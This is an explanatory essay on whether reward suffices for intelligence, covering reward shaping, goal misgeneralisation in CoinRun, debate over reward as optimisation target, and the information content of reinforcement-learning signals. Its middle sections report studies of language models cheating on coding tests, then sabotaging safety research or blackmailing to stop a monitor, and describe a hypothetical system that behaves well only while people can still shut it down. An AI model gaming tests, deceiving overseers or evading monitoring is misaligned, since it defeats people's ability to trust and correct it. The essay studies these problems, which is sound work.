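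Each potential after the first cancels, just as the intermediate utilities did for the plant-watering robot. The last one drops out because it must be 0 if the task ends, and discounting shrinks it to 0 if the task never ends. The total added reward depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

For example, a squirrel is two steps from a tree with a nut worth 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The starting point has a potential of 4, the halfway point 8 and the tree 0. The last column of the table replaces the potentials with a bonus of 4 for every step towards the tree.

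| Route | Original return | With potentials | With the simple bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the tree | 9.00 | 5.00 | 16.60 |
| Halfway, back to the start, then to the tree | 7.29 | 3.29 | 17.45 |
| Back and forth for ever | 0 | −4.00 | 21.05 |

Payments based on potentials lower every return by 4, so the direct route is still best, whereas with the simple bonus the squirrel does best by never reaching the nut. Ng and his co-authors also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, only payments based on potentials are sure to leave the best policy unchanged.

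The payments can still affect what an agent learns in a limited time. Many algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives these payments makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive them but starts with Q-values based on the potentials. The designer can therefore give the agent the same hint through the reward or through its initial Q-values.

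### What behaviour reveals about a reward

Researchers who infer a reward from behaviour face the reverse ambiguity, because the same behaviour can fit different rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much various kinds of evidence can reveal about the reward, even with unlimited data.

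Perfect behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much, so it fits any reward with the same best actions. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward, provided that it makes worse mistakes less often, according to a known formula. The same applies to people's comparisons. Someone who always prefers two nuts to one reveals only that they prefer two. If they sometimes choose one nut by mistake, the usual formula for learned rewards converts the frequency of their mistakes into a difference in score. But the inference fails if people's mistakes don't follow the formula, and Skalse and colleagues doubt that such assumptions hold perfectly in practice.

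Some ambiguity remains even when the mistakes follow the formula. Suppose a squirrel jumps for a branch and lands on it half the time. A reward of 1 for landing and 0 for falling averages 0.5 per jump, but so does a reward of 0 for landing and 1 for falling. The squirrel has the same reason to jump either way, so we can't tell from its choices which reward it has. In a calmer wood, where it lands 90 per cent of the time, the first reward averages 0.9 and the second 0.1, so its choices there could differ.

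Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on where the agent ends up. If the only evidence is the agent's choices in one environment, it places no limit on an action's average reward in another environment where the action's possible outcomes have different odds. A direct comparison of a landing with a fall would settle the squirrel's case, and evidence from several environments can also help.

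The ambiguity is mostly harmless to someone who only wants the best policy for the original environment, since the rewards that fit the evidence usually have the same best policy there. But if the agent moves to a new environment, an engineer who has watched it behave perfectly for years may still not know what it would pursue.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent that receives its reward directly has a similar problem. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. The levels vary widely, but the coin is always at the far right.

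If every training level has a coin at its right-hand wall, an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that simply goes right will follow the same path and collect the coin at the same moment. They earn the same return on every level, so no amount of further training on such levels can favour one over the other. The reward would distinguish them if a right-hand wall had no coin, because reaching that wall earns nothing, but the agents never meet such a wall in training.

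Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The proportion of coins collected can hide this failure, because an agent that goes right often runs into the coin by accident. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with randomly placed coins, compared with a baseline of 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

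In other games, Langosco and colleagues found different substitutes for the intended goal. They trained one agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It picked the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in its training determined whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice must have come from the agent's inductive biases. They trained another agent to open chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them.

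The same reward produced two aims within a single agent. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An actor aiming for the positions the critic valued most would have stopped at the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent kept moving right and passed through.

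Researchers call these failures goal misgeneralisation. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it by what a system does in a new situation. Its behaviour must fit a goal other than the intended one, though the system need not represent that goal internally. The system must also still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra training or a change of prompt would get it to perform the task.

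In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside a bot that did so. When the researchers replaced the bot with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, even though it would have done better by standing still. The agent could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to detect the mistake.

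These early demonstrations were mostly in small worlds, and Shah and colleagues admit that they designed many of their examples to produce failures. The demonstrations show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how often it does. They also barely weaken the claim that reward produces abilities, because an agent that runs past the coin has still learned to jump and to avoid monsters.

### Does a trained agent aim at its reward?

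Getting as much reward as possible is also a goal that fits everything an agent experiences in training. In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against expecting a clever agent to settle on this goal just because its designer is selecting for high reward. His slogan was "reward is not the optimisation target".

His argument starts from how the reward enters the learning process. In a simple policy-gradient method, the algorithm changes the parameters θ of the agent's network after each action by

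Δθ = αG ∇ log π(A | H)

Here π(A | H) is the probability the network gave to action A after history H, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes A more likely. G is the return that followed, and α is a small constant. The return affects only the size and sign of the change. The network doesn't need to receive the return as an input or represent it internally.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later find out that the button causes the reward. But if it has come to care about clearing rubbish, it has no reason to take over the button. It also has some reason not to, since rewarding itself for pressing the button would turn it into a robot that no longer clears rubbish.

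Turner replies that selecting for reward selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward in training. If the goal is the only red object in the room, the designer also selects for agents that seek red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly care about things like food and friends.

Silver and colleagues take reward maximisation as the agent's objective, so Turner's argument concerns the step from their theory to real machines. One of several replies to Turner is that "the agent's objective" is ambiguous. When many researchers say that reinforcement learning maximises reward, they mean that the training algorithm adjusts a policy to increase reward. It doesn't follow that the finished policy aims at reward, and critics say that fewer experts believed it did than Turner supposed. These critics accept Turner's main point but make it less surprising.

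A stronger reply is that Turner had mainly analysed methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. An agent that plans may instead estimate the reward from several courses of action and choose the highest, so it seems to aim at reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, the writer gwern had argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. However, such an agent maximises its estimate of the reward, which may be wrong in new places. If it planned with the CoinRun critic's values, it would head for a wall with no coin. Planning brings the agent closer to maximising reward only if its estimates also generalise correctly.

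Defenders can also cite theorems that guarantee an algorithm will find the policy with the highest return, but these usually require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. Turner points out that a real agent that explored this way would soon destroy itself. His argument is about what an actual learner learns during training, which theorems about an ideal learner's eventual behavior don't address.

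Language models weaken one of Turner's original arguments. He had assumed that an agent learns to care about other things before it knows what reward is. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner has accepted this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

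A model that cheats on coding tests by printing the expected answers may aim to get reward, to pass the tests or to look successful to its user. Its output is the same in all three cases, so a researcher can't tell from the cheating alone which aim it has. To separate these aims, the researcher would have to offer the model a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward. Turner's argument shows that a trained agent won't necessarily aim at its reward, but it doesn't rule out that some agents will.

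### The same reward with different instructions

Since 2025, researchers have tested the effect of context more directly by keeping the reward fixed and changing only the text they give a language model during training. The reward in these experiments is usually faulty, but the comparison is still valid because every model gets the same one.

Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can also start to behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to exploit faulty coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy the Anthropic group tried was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in the training prompt that the cheating is acceptable.

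Jose and Stastny repeated the comparison with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail, and the prompt described ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Every model was rewarded for passing the tests. One group was trained with only this prompt. For a second group, the prompt added that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". A third group was trained without that sentence, but was first trained on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults.

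Afterwards, the researchers put the models in situations where they could, for example, use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. They averaged the results into a misalignment score.

| What the model read | Did it learn to cheat? | Misalignment score of each run |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary prompt | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| A prompt that permitted cheating | Yes | On average, close to models that never learned to cheat |
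| Approving documents, then the ordinary prompt | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The models that had read the documents spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, yet they became the most misaligned. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and bad character instead of breaking it. When they used other documents to link reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, the same reward made the model's moral reasoning much more consequentialist. The reward had no such effect on a model that hadn't read those documents.

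The CoinRun problem helps explain why the permission works. If every training prompt permits cheating, then "cheat" and "cheat only when the prompt permits it" earn the same reward, just as "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand wall" do in CoinRun. The designer deliberately makes the reward fit the conditional rule, which is harmless, and hopes the model will learn that one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly explains the method as changing which prompts the model associates with the behaviour.

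Other experiments fit this explanation. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time when the prompt included a sentence hinting that cheating would pass the test, and almost never when the researchers removed that sentence. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues trained models to imitate examples of cheating, without using any reward. With two of the four prompts they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before, even though every example was a cheat.

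*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes a related method, recontextualisation, in which the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. This separates the prompt from the behaviour even more cleanly, because the change of prompt can't affect which answers the model produces in that round, only what it learns from them. Anthropic reports that Azarbal and colleagues reduced reward hacking by changing prompts in this way during reinforcement learning.

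The effect isn't fully reliable. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. *Shallow Beliefs* covers only one model and one set of tasks.

A prompt may also still trigger the unwanted behaviour. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned models on reckless advice with a form of inoculation prompting. When they later reused the training prompt, between 12 and 32 per cent of answers were misaligned in the cases where the test was informative. If a model has learned to behave badly only when the prompt permits it, a user can bring out that behaviour by giving permission. Anthropic has nevertheless used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

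### Would a richer world remove the ambiguity?

Defenders of the reward-is-enough hypothesis can answer that CoinRun is the kind of narrow environment they consider inadequate. In a rich world, the coin would not always lie on the right. An agent that always went right would keep missing coins, and if it kept learning, it would eventually correct itself.

There is good evidence that variety in the training levels matters. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, and the agents became much better at pursuing it. A rough calculation suggests that the necessary difference in reward can be very small. The coin gives a reward of 10, and an agent that ignores it still gets it by accident in about 55.5 per cent of levels where the coin is placed at random. On those levels, it earns an average of 10 × 0.445 = 4.45 points less than an agent that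 always finds the coin. If they make up 2 per cent of all levels, the average difference across all levels is only about 0.09 points. Without any randomly placed coins, the agent loses no reward by ignoring the coin, so training doesn't correct it.

More variety is not always enough. In another maze game, Langosco and colleagues first always put the reward, a piece of cheese, in the top right corner, then let it appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner. The location may have been easier to learn than the look of the cheese.

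A designer also has to know what to vary in training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the Covid-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. It may have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings she would like. Nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in its training. A richer world contains more situations that could expose a wrong goal, but it also contains more features that stay constant and more substitute goals that usually lead to reward.

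Reward is also not the only way to correct the goal. In the 2023 CoinRun test, an agent with a different learning algorithm, called ACE, pursued the coin correctly after it kept learning in levels with randomly placed coins, where it received no information about rewards. The standard agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the algorithm and how much from the extra experience.

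Shah and colleagues tested continual learning in a small world where an agent earned reward by chopping down trees. The agent learned throughout its life, and nobody reset the world after a mistake. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing, so the best policy was to leave some alone. At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always earned it more reward, and its experience fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilful, it usually cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually a few trees grew back and it learned to chop sustainably.

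Continual learning removed the ambiguity here, but only after the agent had acted on the wrong goal, and only because the forest could recover. When the researchers changed the rules so that no trees could grow back once all of them were gone, the agent still cut them all down and could not earn reward again.

Shah and colleagues also describe a system that pursues an unintended goal but knows that people will shut it down if it misbehaves. It therefore does exactly what they want while they can still stop it, and earns the same rewards as a system with the intended goal. More varied training and further learning would not distinguish the two systems unless some situation led the first to reveal its goal while people could still correct it.

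## Whether the reward signal carries enough to learn from

The CoinRun agents learned useful skills along with the wrong goal. Herbert Roitblat's complaint in TechTalks is that the reward-is-enough hypothesis doesn't explain how an agent comes to learn anything at all. He reduces the argument of Silver and his co-authors to three propositions:

1. Maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence.
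2. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
3. Success at achieving goals means maximising reward.

Together, these amount to the claim that maximising reward is enough to produce the ability to maximise reward. Roitblat compares this to a joke by Molière, in which a would-be doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

Roitblat sees the same fault in B. F. Skinner's behaviourism. Under Skinner's theory, someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" must have been rewarded before for saying that word in response to some feature of the painting. Noam Chomsky objected that the person might equally have said "crooked" or "let's get some lunch", and that Skinner could neither identify the feature nor show that there had been a reward. "Reward is enough" is open to a similar objection, because one can explain almost any ability afterwards by supposing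 that the environment demanded it. Some traits have no such purpose, and an ability could be a side effect of something else. Roitblat cites Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's example of the decorated triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice, which exist only because the arches leave gaps there.

The charge of circularity holds for general intelligence if one defines it as the ability to maximise reward, but not for particular abilities. For example, it isn't true by definition that a squirrel needs memory to earn the highest return. One can check this by calculating returns, as with the squirrel that forgets where its store is, but only if someone first specifies the reward, the environment and the ability. Silver and his co-authors seldom do, so Roitblat has a stronger case when he calls the hypothesis vague.

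### The best policy and the learner

Even if the best policy in a rich environment exhibits every ability on the list, a learner won't necessarily find it. The best policy for opening a safe is to enter the right combination, but putting more money in the safe doesn't help anyone learn the combination.

Roitblat argues that rewards can only select from the alternatives an agent already has. A mouse in a cave will not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however great the reward. This example is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because "Reward is enough" counts an animal's body as part of its environment, and no policy for a mouse's body includes flight. An agent can also combine simple actions into sequences it has never tried, so new behaviour can appear without anybody supplying it. But there are so many possible sequences that the time an agent takes to find a good one depends on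 how much it learns from each attempt.

### Bits per episode

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent wins a fraction p of its episodes and learns only whether it won, the average information in each result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A win-or-loss reward carries an average of 1 bit per episode when the agent wins 50 per cent of the time, 0.47 bits when it wins 10 per cent and 0.08 bits when it wins 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, a win carries 6.6 bits, but the agent nearly always loses, and each loss carries only 0.014 bits. An agent that wins 99 per cent of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per episode.

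A language model that learns by predicting text gets feedback on every token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of 1 per cent, seeing that token supplies 6.6 bits of information, even if the model would have guessed a different one. A win-or-lose reward shows an agent only whether its own answer was right, without showing it the right answer.

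In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much less information a model gets from rewards than from predicting text. A model with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens can gain at most about 16 bits from each token of text, and probably about 3 bits once it predicts well. A model that learns to reason from rewards may write more than 10,000 tokens before its answer is marked correct or incorrect, so it gains less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an attempt at a task that would take a person hours needs about a million tokens. He concludes that moving from text prediction to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

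John Schulman reached a similar estimate in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, also from 2025. In a simple policy-gradient method, the return affects only the size and sign of each change, so everything new the model learns about the reward from each attempt comes from a single number. A number with only two possible values carries at most one bit. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on about 5.3 million attempts, which by this count supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

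Schulman's group tested one consequence of the argument using LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original parameters alone and trains a small add-on. In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters practised about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, and so received at most 320,000 bits from its rewards. Training an add-on with about 3 million parameters worked as well as training the whole model. Earlier research suggests a network can store 2 bits per parameter, so everything the model learned would have fitted into about 6 million bits. That is consistent with Schulman's estimate but doesn't confirm it, because 6 million bits is almost twenty times the most the model could have received.

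Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, was comparing reinforcement learning with other kinds of learning before reasoning models existed. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), he told a conference in 2016 that if intelligence is a cake, most of it is unsupervised learning, such as predicting what comes next. Learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) estimated that reinforcement learning provides a few bits of information for some samples, labels provide 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and predicting video provides millions of bits per sample, although he called the last kind "unreliable". He added that he was not criticizing reinforcement learning, which his own laboratory used.

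His slides also quote an argument by Geoffrey Hinton that only the senses supply enough information to set all the brain's connections. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and lives for about 10⁹ seconds, so it would need about 100,000 pieces of information per second. Even a reward worth 10 bits every second for a lifetime would supply only 10¹⁰ bits, or one bit for every 10,000 connections. But a brain may not need to learn a separate value for each connection, so we can't infer from this how much information it needs.

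Counting bits also doesn't measure how useful they are. A model that predicts the exact wording of a hasty internet comment gains almost useless information, as Ord concedes, while learning whether it solved a problem is nearly always relevant to solving the next one. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes this its main argument. Reinforcement learning often improves a language model greatly within a few hundred or thousand steps, and sometimes within ten. Training the model to imitate its own successful answers gives feedback on every token but works less well, according to the essay, because most of that feedback concerns incidental wording, which obscures the part that affects success.

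The essay describes itself as speculative and reports no new experiments. It also accepts that the reward signal carries few bits. Those bits can be enough to adjust a model that has already learned a great deal from text, but the essay says an agent could not learn a language from scratch by reward, because it would have to learn too much. If that is right, it counts directly against the learning conjecture, which says reward would produce language, among other abilities.

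### Finding the first reward

An agent can't learn from rewards it never earns. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for opening a safe that has two buttons and opens after one particular sequence of 20 presses. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, so an agent that presses at random needs that many attempts on average. Even an agent that never repeated a sequence would need about 524,000 on average. Until the first success, every return is 0, so a simple policy-gradient method doesn't update the policy.

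Feedback along the way makes an enormous difference.

| When the agent gets feedback | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Only after the 20th press | 1,048,576 |
| After the 10th and 20th presses | About 2,048 |
| After every press, with a mistake ending the attempt | 11 |

With feedback at the halfway point, the agent needs 1,024 attempts on average to find the first ten presses and another 1,024 to find the last ten. With feedback after every press, it gets the combination's 20 bits of information one at a time, so it guesses wrong about ten times and never has to repeat a mistake.

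Silver and colleagues build such feedback into their definition of the problem. For long or endless streams of experience, they write that "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible". A squirrel gets feedback whenever it eats, so its situation is not much like the safe. But a nut it buries in autumn may not feed it until late winter, and many of the abilities on the list bring reward only after a long delay. A designer could reward the steps in between, but for the safe, the designer would already have to know the combination, and the reward would then contain the knowledge the agent was supposed to discover.

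Language models have the same problem on hard questions. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model learns by comparing several answers to one question, so if all of them fail, it learns nothing from them. With a success rate of 1 per cent and groups of eight, all eight fail about 92 per cent of the time (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92). Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that when success is rare, reliably estimating even one component of the right change to the model takes about 1/p attempts, where p is the success rate. If p is 0.1 per cent, that is about 1,000 attempts.

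Developers mostly avoid the problem by first training the model on text that resembles successful work. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes exploration in general as still far from solved, and says the current plan relies on the hope that human examples will either cover every valuable task or teach the model to explore.

### Which action earned the reward

Once an agent has succeeded, it has to work out which of its actions helped. Researchers call this credit assignment. Someone who wins a chess game in 40 moves may have played two excellent moves, one blunder that the opponent missed and 37 moves that made little difference. If the only feedback is the win, a simple algorithm makes all 40 moves more likely to be played again.

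Over many games the errors cancel out, because good moves turn up in wins more often than bad ones. But this can take a very large number of games. If one opening move wins 51 per cent of games and another wins 50 per cent, a player has to try each about 20,000 times before the difference between their win rates is twice its standard error.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent problem in language models. Its version of GRPO gives each answer a credit equal to its reward minus the group's average. If one program out of four passes its tests, the average is 0.25, so every token in the successful program gets a credit of 0.75 and every token in the other three gets −0.25, even if one of those three was correct except for a single character.

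### What else an agent can learn from

Silver and colleagues anticipated the worry that the reward signal is "too impoverished". They answered that an effective agent can use the rest of its experience to help it earn reward. It can learn to estimate future rewards and treat the estimates as feedback, learn to predict its observations and use the predictions to plan, and watch other agents.

Learning from one's own estimates is called bootstrapping. After each step, the agent corrects its earlier estimate with the same prediction error that dopamine neurons are thought to report:

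V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The error is the term in brackets, and α sets how far the agent moves its estimate each time. Suppose a squirrel values its present branch at 2 and jumps to a branch it values at 8, without finding any food. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 2 = 5.2, so the squirrel raises its value for the first branch to 2 + 0.5 × 5.2 = 4.6, even though the step earned no reward.

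This spreads information about a reward back to earlier states. The next squirrel starts with estimates of 0 and repeatedly follows a route through branches A, B and C to a nut worth 10.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first run | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After the second run | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After the third run | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

With more runs, the estimates approach their correct values of 8.1, 9 and 10. If the squirrel later reaches B by a new route, it can tell that the route was good without waiting for the nut. A chess player with good estimates can likewise recognise a blunder as soon as the position gets worse. Bootstrapping is therefore a strong reply to the problem of credit assignment.

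It is a much weaker reply to the problem of exploration. If all the estimates start at 0, every error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 until the safe first opens, so there is nothing to spread. LeCun makes a broader point in his slides: "Predicting a value function is not enough."

Watching others helps more with the safe, because seeing someone open it once shows all 20 presses. But someone must first find the combination, and the observer has to recognise which movements matter.

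In games, an agent can also get more information from each reward by playing against itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, receives a reward of 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. A beginner that beats a champion once in 1,000 games gets about 0.01 bits of information per game. Against a copy of itself, it wins half the time and gets a full bit per game if there are no draws, almost 90 times as much. The opponent improves with the agent, so the games stay informative. AlphaZero also searches through possible moves, so one can't attribute its success to self-play alone. Some natural environments are similar because an animal's rivals also learn, but problems such as surviving the winter don't involve an opponent that improves with the animal.

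Silver and colleagues admit that learning efficiently in complex environments is hard, and that this has led researchers to study simpler problems. They suspect that the simplifications avoid difficulties any broadly capable intelligence will have to face, and they prefer to work on complex environments directly. This is a reasonable way to choose a research programme, but it doesn't indicate how much experience an agent would need.

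### Is reward still what is enough?

If an agent gets a million bits from predicting what it sees for every bit it gets from reward, it seems odd to credit the reward with its intelligence. Silver and his co-authors can answer that the reward only sets the agent's objective, and that they never claimed it was the only thing the agent learns from. On this reading, their view is closer to LeCun's than his cake analogy suggests, because the agent in his slides also has an objective, to minimize a long-term cost, and learns most of what it knows by prediction.

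This answer protects the reward-is-enough hypothesis but makes the learning conjecture harder to assess. If an agent discovers for itself that learning to predict its surroundings brings more reward, then reward did lead it to learn, but if a designer has to add prediction as a separate training objective, the designer has supplied something that reward failed to produce. Training the same agent with and without the added objective can show how much it contributes.

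Curiosity is a borderline case. A designer can give the agent a bonus for reaching states it has rarely seen, or for observations it failed to predict. Suppose the safe displays the number of correct presses so far and resets after a mistake. An agent rewarded for seeing new numbers will try to reach 1, then 2, then 3, and will open the safe after about 11 attempts, as if every correct press had been rewarded. The bonus is still a single number, and Silver and colleagues allow an agent's internal reward to differ from the designer's goal as long as it serves that goal. But the agent now gets its information from the display. If the safe showed a different random picture after every press, right or wrong, the same bonus would be useless, because every press would lead to something new.

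### Feedback in words

Many environments supply more than a score. A program that fails usually produces an error message, and a reader can explain what is wrong with an essay. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two reviews, one calling an answer correct but redundant and the other calling an answer compact but full of typing errors. Both reviews might become a score of 0.8, although the answers need different corrections.

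Hübotter and colleagues use written feedback to assign credit. The model answers a question, reads the feedback and then recalculates the probability of each token in its original answer. The credit for a token is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. A token whose probability falls from 0.6 to 0.06 gets −2.3, and one whose probability stays the same gets 0. In one example, a model wrote a function to list the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The negative credit fell mainly on the part of the code that contained the mistake.

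On a set of competitive programming problems, this method reached 48.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 41.2 per cent for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many answers. The group also tried it on problems so hard that 64 attempts by the original model had less than a 3 per cent chance of including a solution. On these, the method needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling did, because a model that reads error messages can learn from failed attempts, while GRPO can't learn from such a problem until it has solved it once.

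Hübotter and colleagues also tested tasks that return only a score, using the model's successful answers as feedback on its failed ones. Their method averaged 70.2 per cent, compared with 66.6 per cent for GRPO, though GRPO scored higher on some subjects, including biology. The environment supplied no extra information in this test, so the improvement came from better use of the answers the model had already produced. This result supports Schulman's earlier warning that the limit of one bit per episode might apply only to policy-gradient methods that learn from a single final reward.

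The new method also has a weakness. It compares the model's choices before and after feedback one token at a time. If an early choice looks harmless at that point but leads the model into a situation it handles badly, the method corrects the later errors but not the early choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that this can produce a worse policy than necessary, even in a two-step problem.

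Song and colleagues tested two other ways of learning from words, one of which is an auxiliary prediction task. A small model answered a question, a much larger model criticised the answer, and the small model tried again. The first method trained the small model to give its improved answer straight away. The second kept the usual reward but also trained the model to predict the criticism, so that it maximised

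J − λℓ

where J is the expected total reward over both attempts, ℓ is the error in predicting the criticism and λ is the weight on that error. In the final tests, the models had to answer without any criticism.

| Test | Before training | Scores only (GRPO) | Learning improved answers | Predicting criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
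| Shortest Path (route puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME24 (harder mathematics) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

Predicting criticism more than doubled the scores on the two kinds of puzzle, even though nobody rewarded the model for its predictions. This is fairly direct evidence that a separate prediction objective can teach a model things it doesn't learn from reward in the same training. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. When the researchers replaced the criticism with a sentence giving only the verdict, correct or incorrect, the first method did worse, so the content of the criticism mattered.

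However, the critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger model's knowledge rather than from the feedback being in words. A learner can also pick up a critic's faults. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses written feedback to guide exploration, warns that training may reinforce any bias in the judges' comments.

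Telling a model only whether its answer is right can still help when the model receives this as text. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) retested models on training questions they had failed in all four attempts after reinforcement learning. The models corrected some of their answers after criticism, even when the criticism stated only whether the answer was right. That statement carries no more information than a score, but a model can use it when reconsidering the question. Some of the corrections may also have been luck, since the models had another attempt.

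Luo and colleagues use no scores. They train a model on questions, answers and the comments that the answers received, then ask it for an answer that would receive a favourable comment. Suppose a model gives a rambling answer 90 per cent of the time and a concise one 10 per cent of the time. A reviewer writes "correct and concise" about 5 per cent of the rambling answers and 90 per cent of the concise ones. Rambling answers with that comment then make up 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 of all answers, and concise ones make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so two-thirds of the answers with the comment are concise. A model that has learned this pattern will give a concise answer two-thirds of the time when asked for one that would receive the comment. The group reports that the method did at least as well as GRPO in early experiments.

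Luo and colleagues open their paper with Sutton's reward hypothesis and present their method as a way of learning without scalar rewards. But they also prove that their method's ideal result is the policy that maximises a scalar reward (the logarithm of the probability of the favourable comment) minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The comments help the model find that policy, but a scalar reward is enough to define it.

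## What priors and inductive biases contribute

An agent's rewards, observations and written feedback all concern things that have already happened. In a new situation it has to go beyond them, and the same experience always fits more than one continuation. The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, gives the puzzle of continuing the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The natural answer is 10, from the formula 2n. But the formula

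2n + (4/3)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

gives the same first four numbers, because one of the brackets is zero each time, and then gives 42. A fifth number would rule out one of these formulas, but many others would still fit.

If two formulas have earned a learner the same reward for correct answers so far, but one predicts 10 next and the other predicts 42, the reward gives the learner no basis for choosing between them in advance. The learner must already prefer one, because of an inductive bias or a prior. Critics of reward-only accounts argue that intelligence depends heavily on such preferences and that the reward doesn't supply them. A defender can answer that a very general preference, such as one for simple formulas, is enough, or that an earlier process of maximising reward produced the preferences.

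### No free lunch

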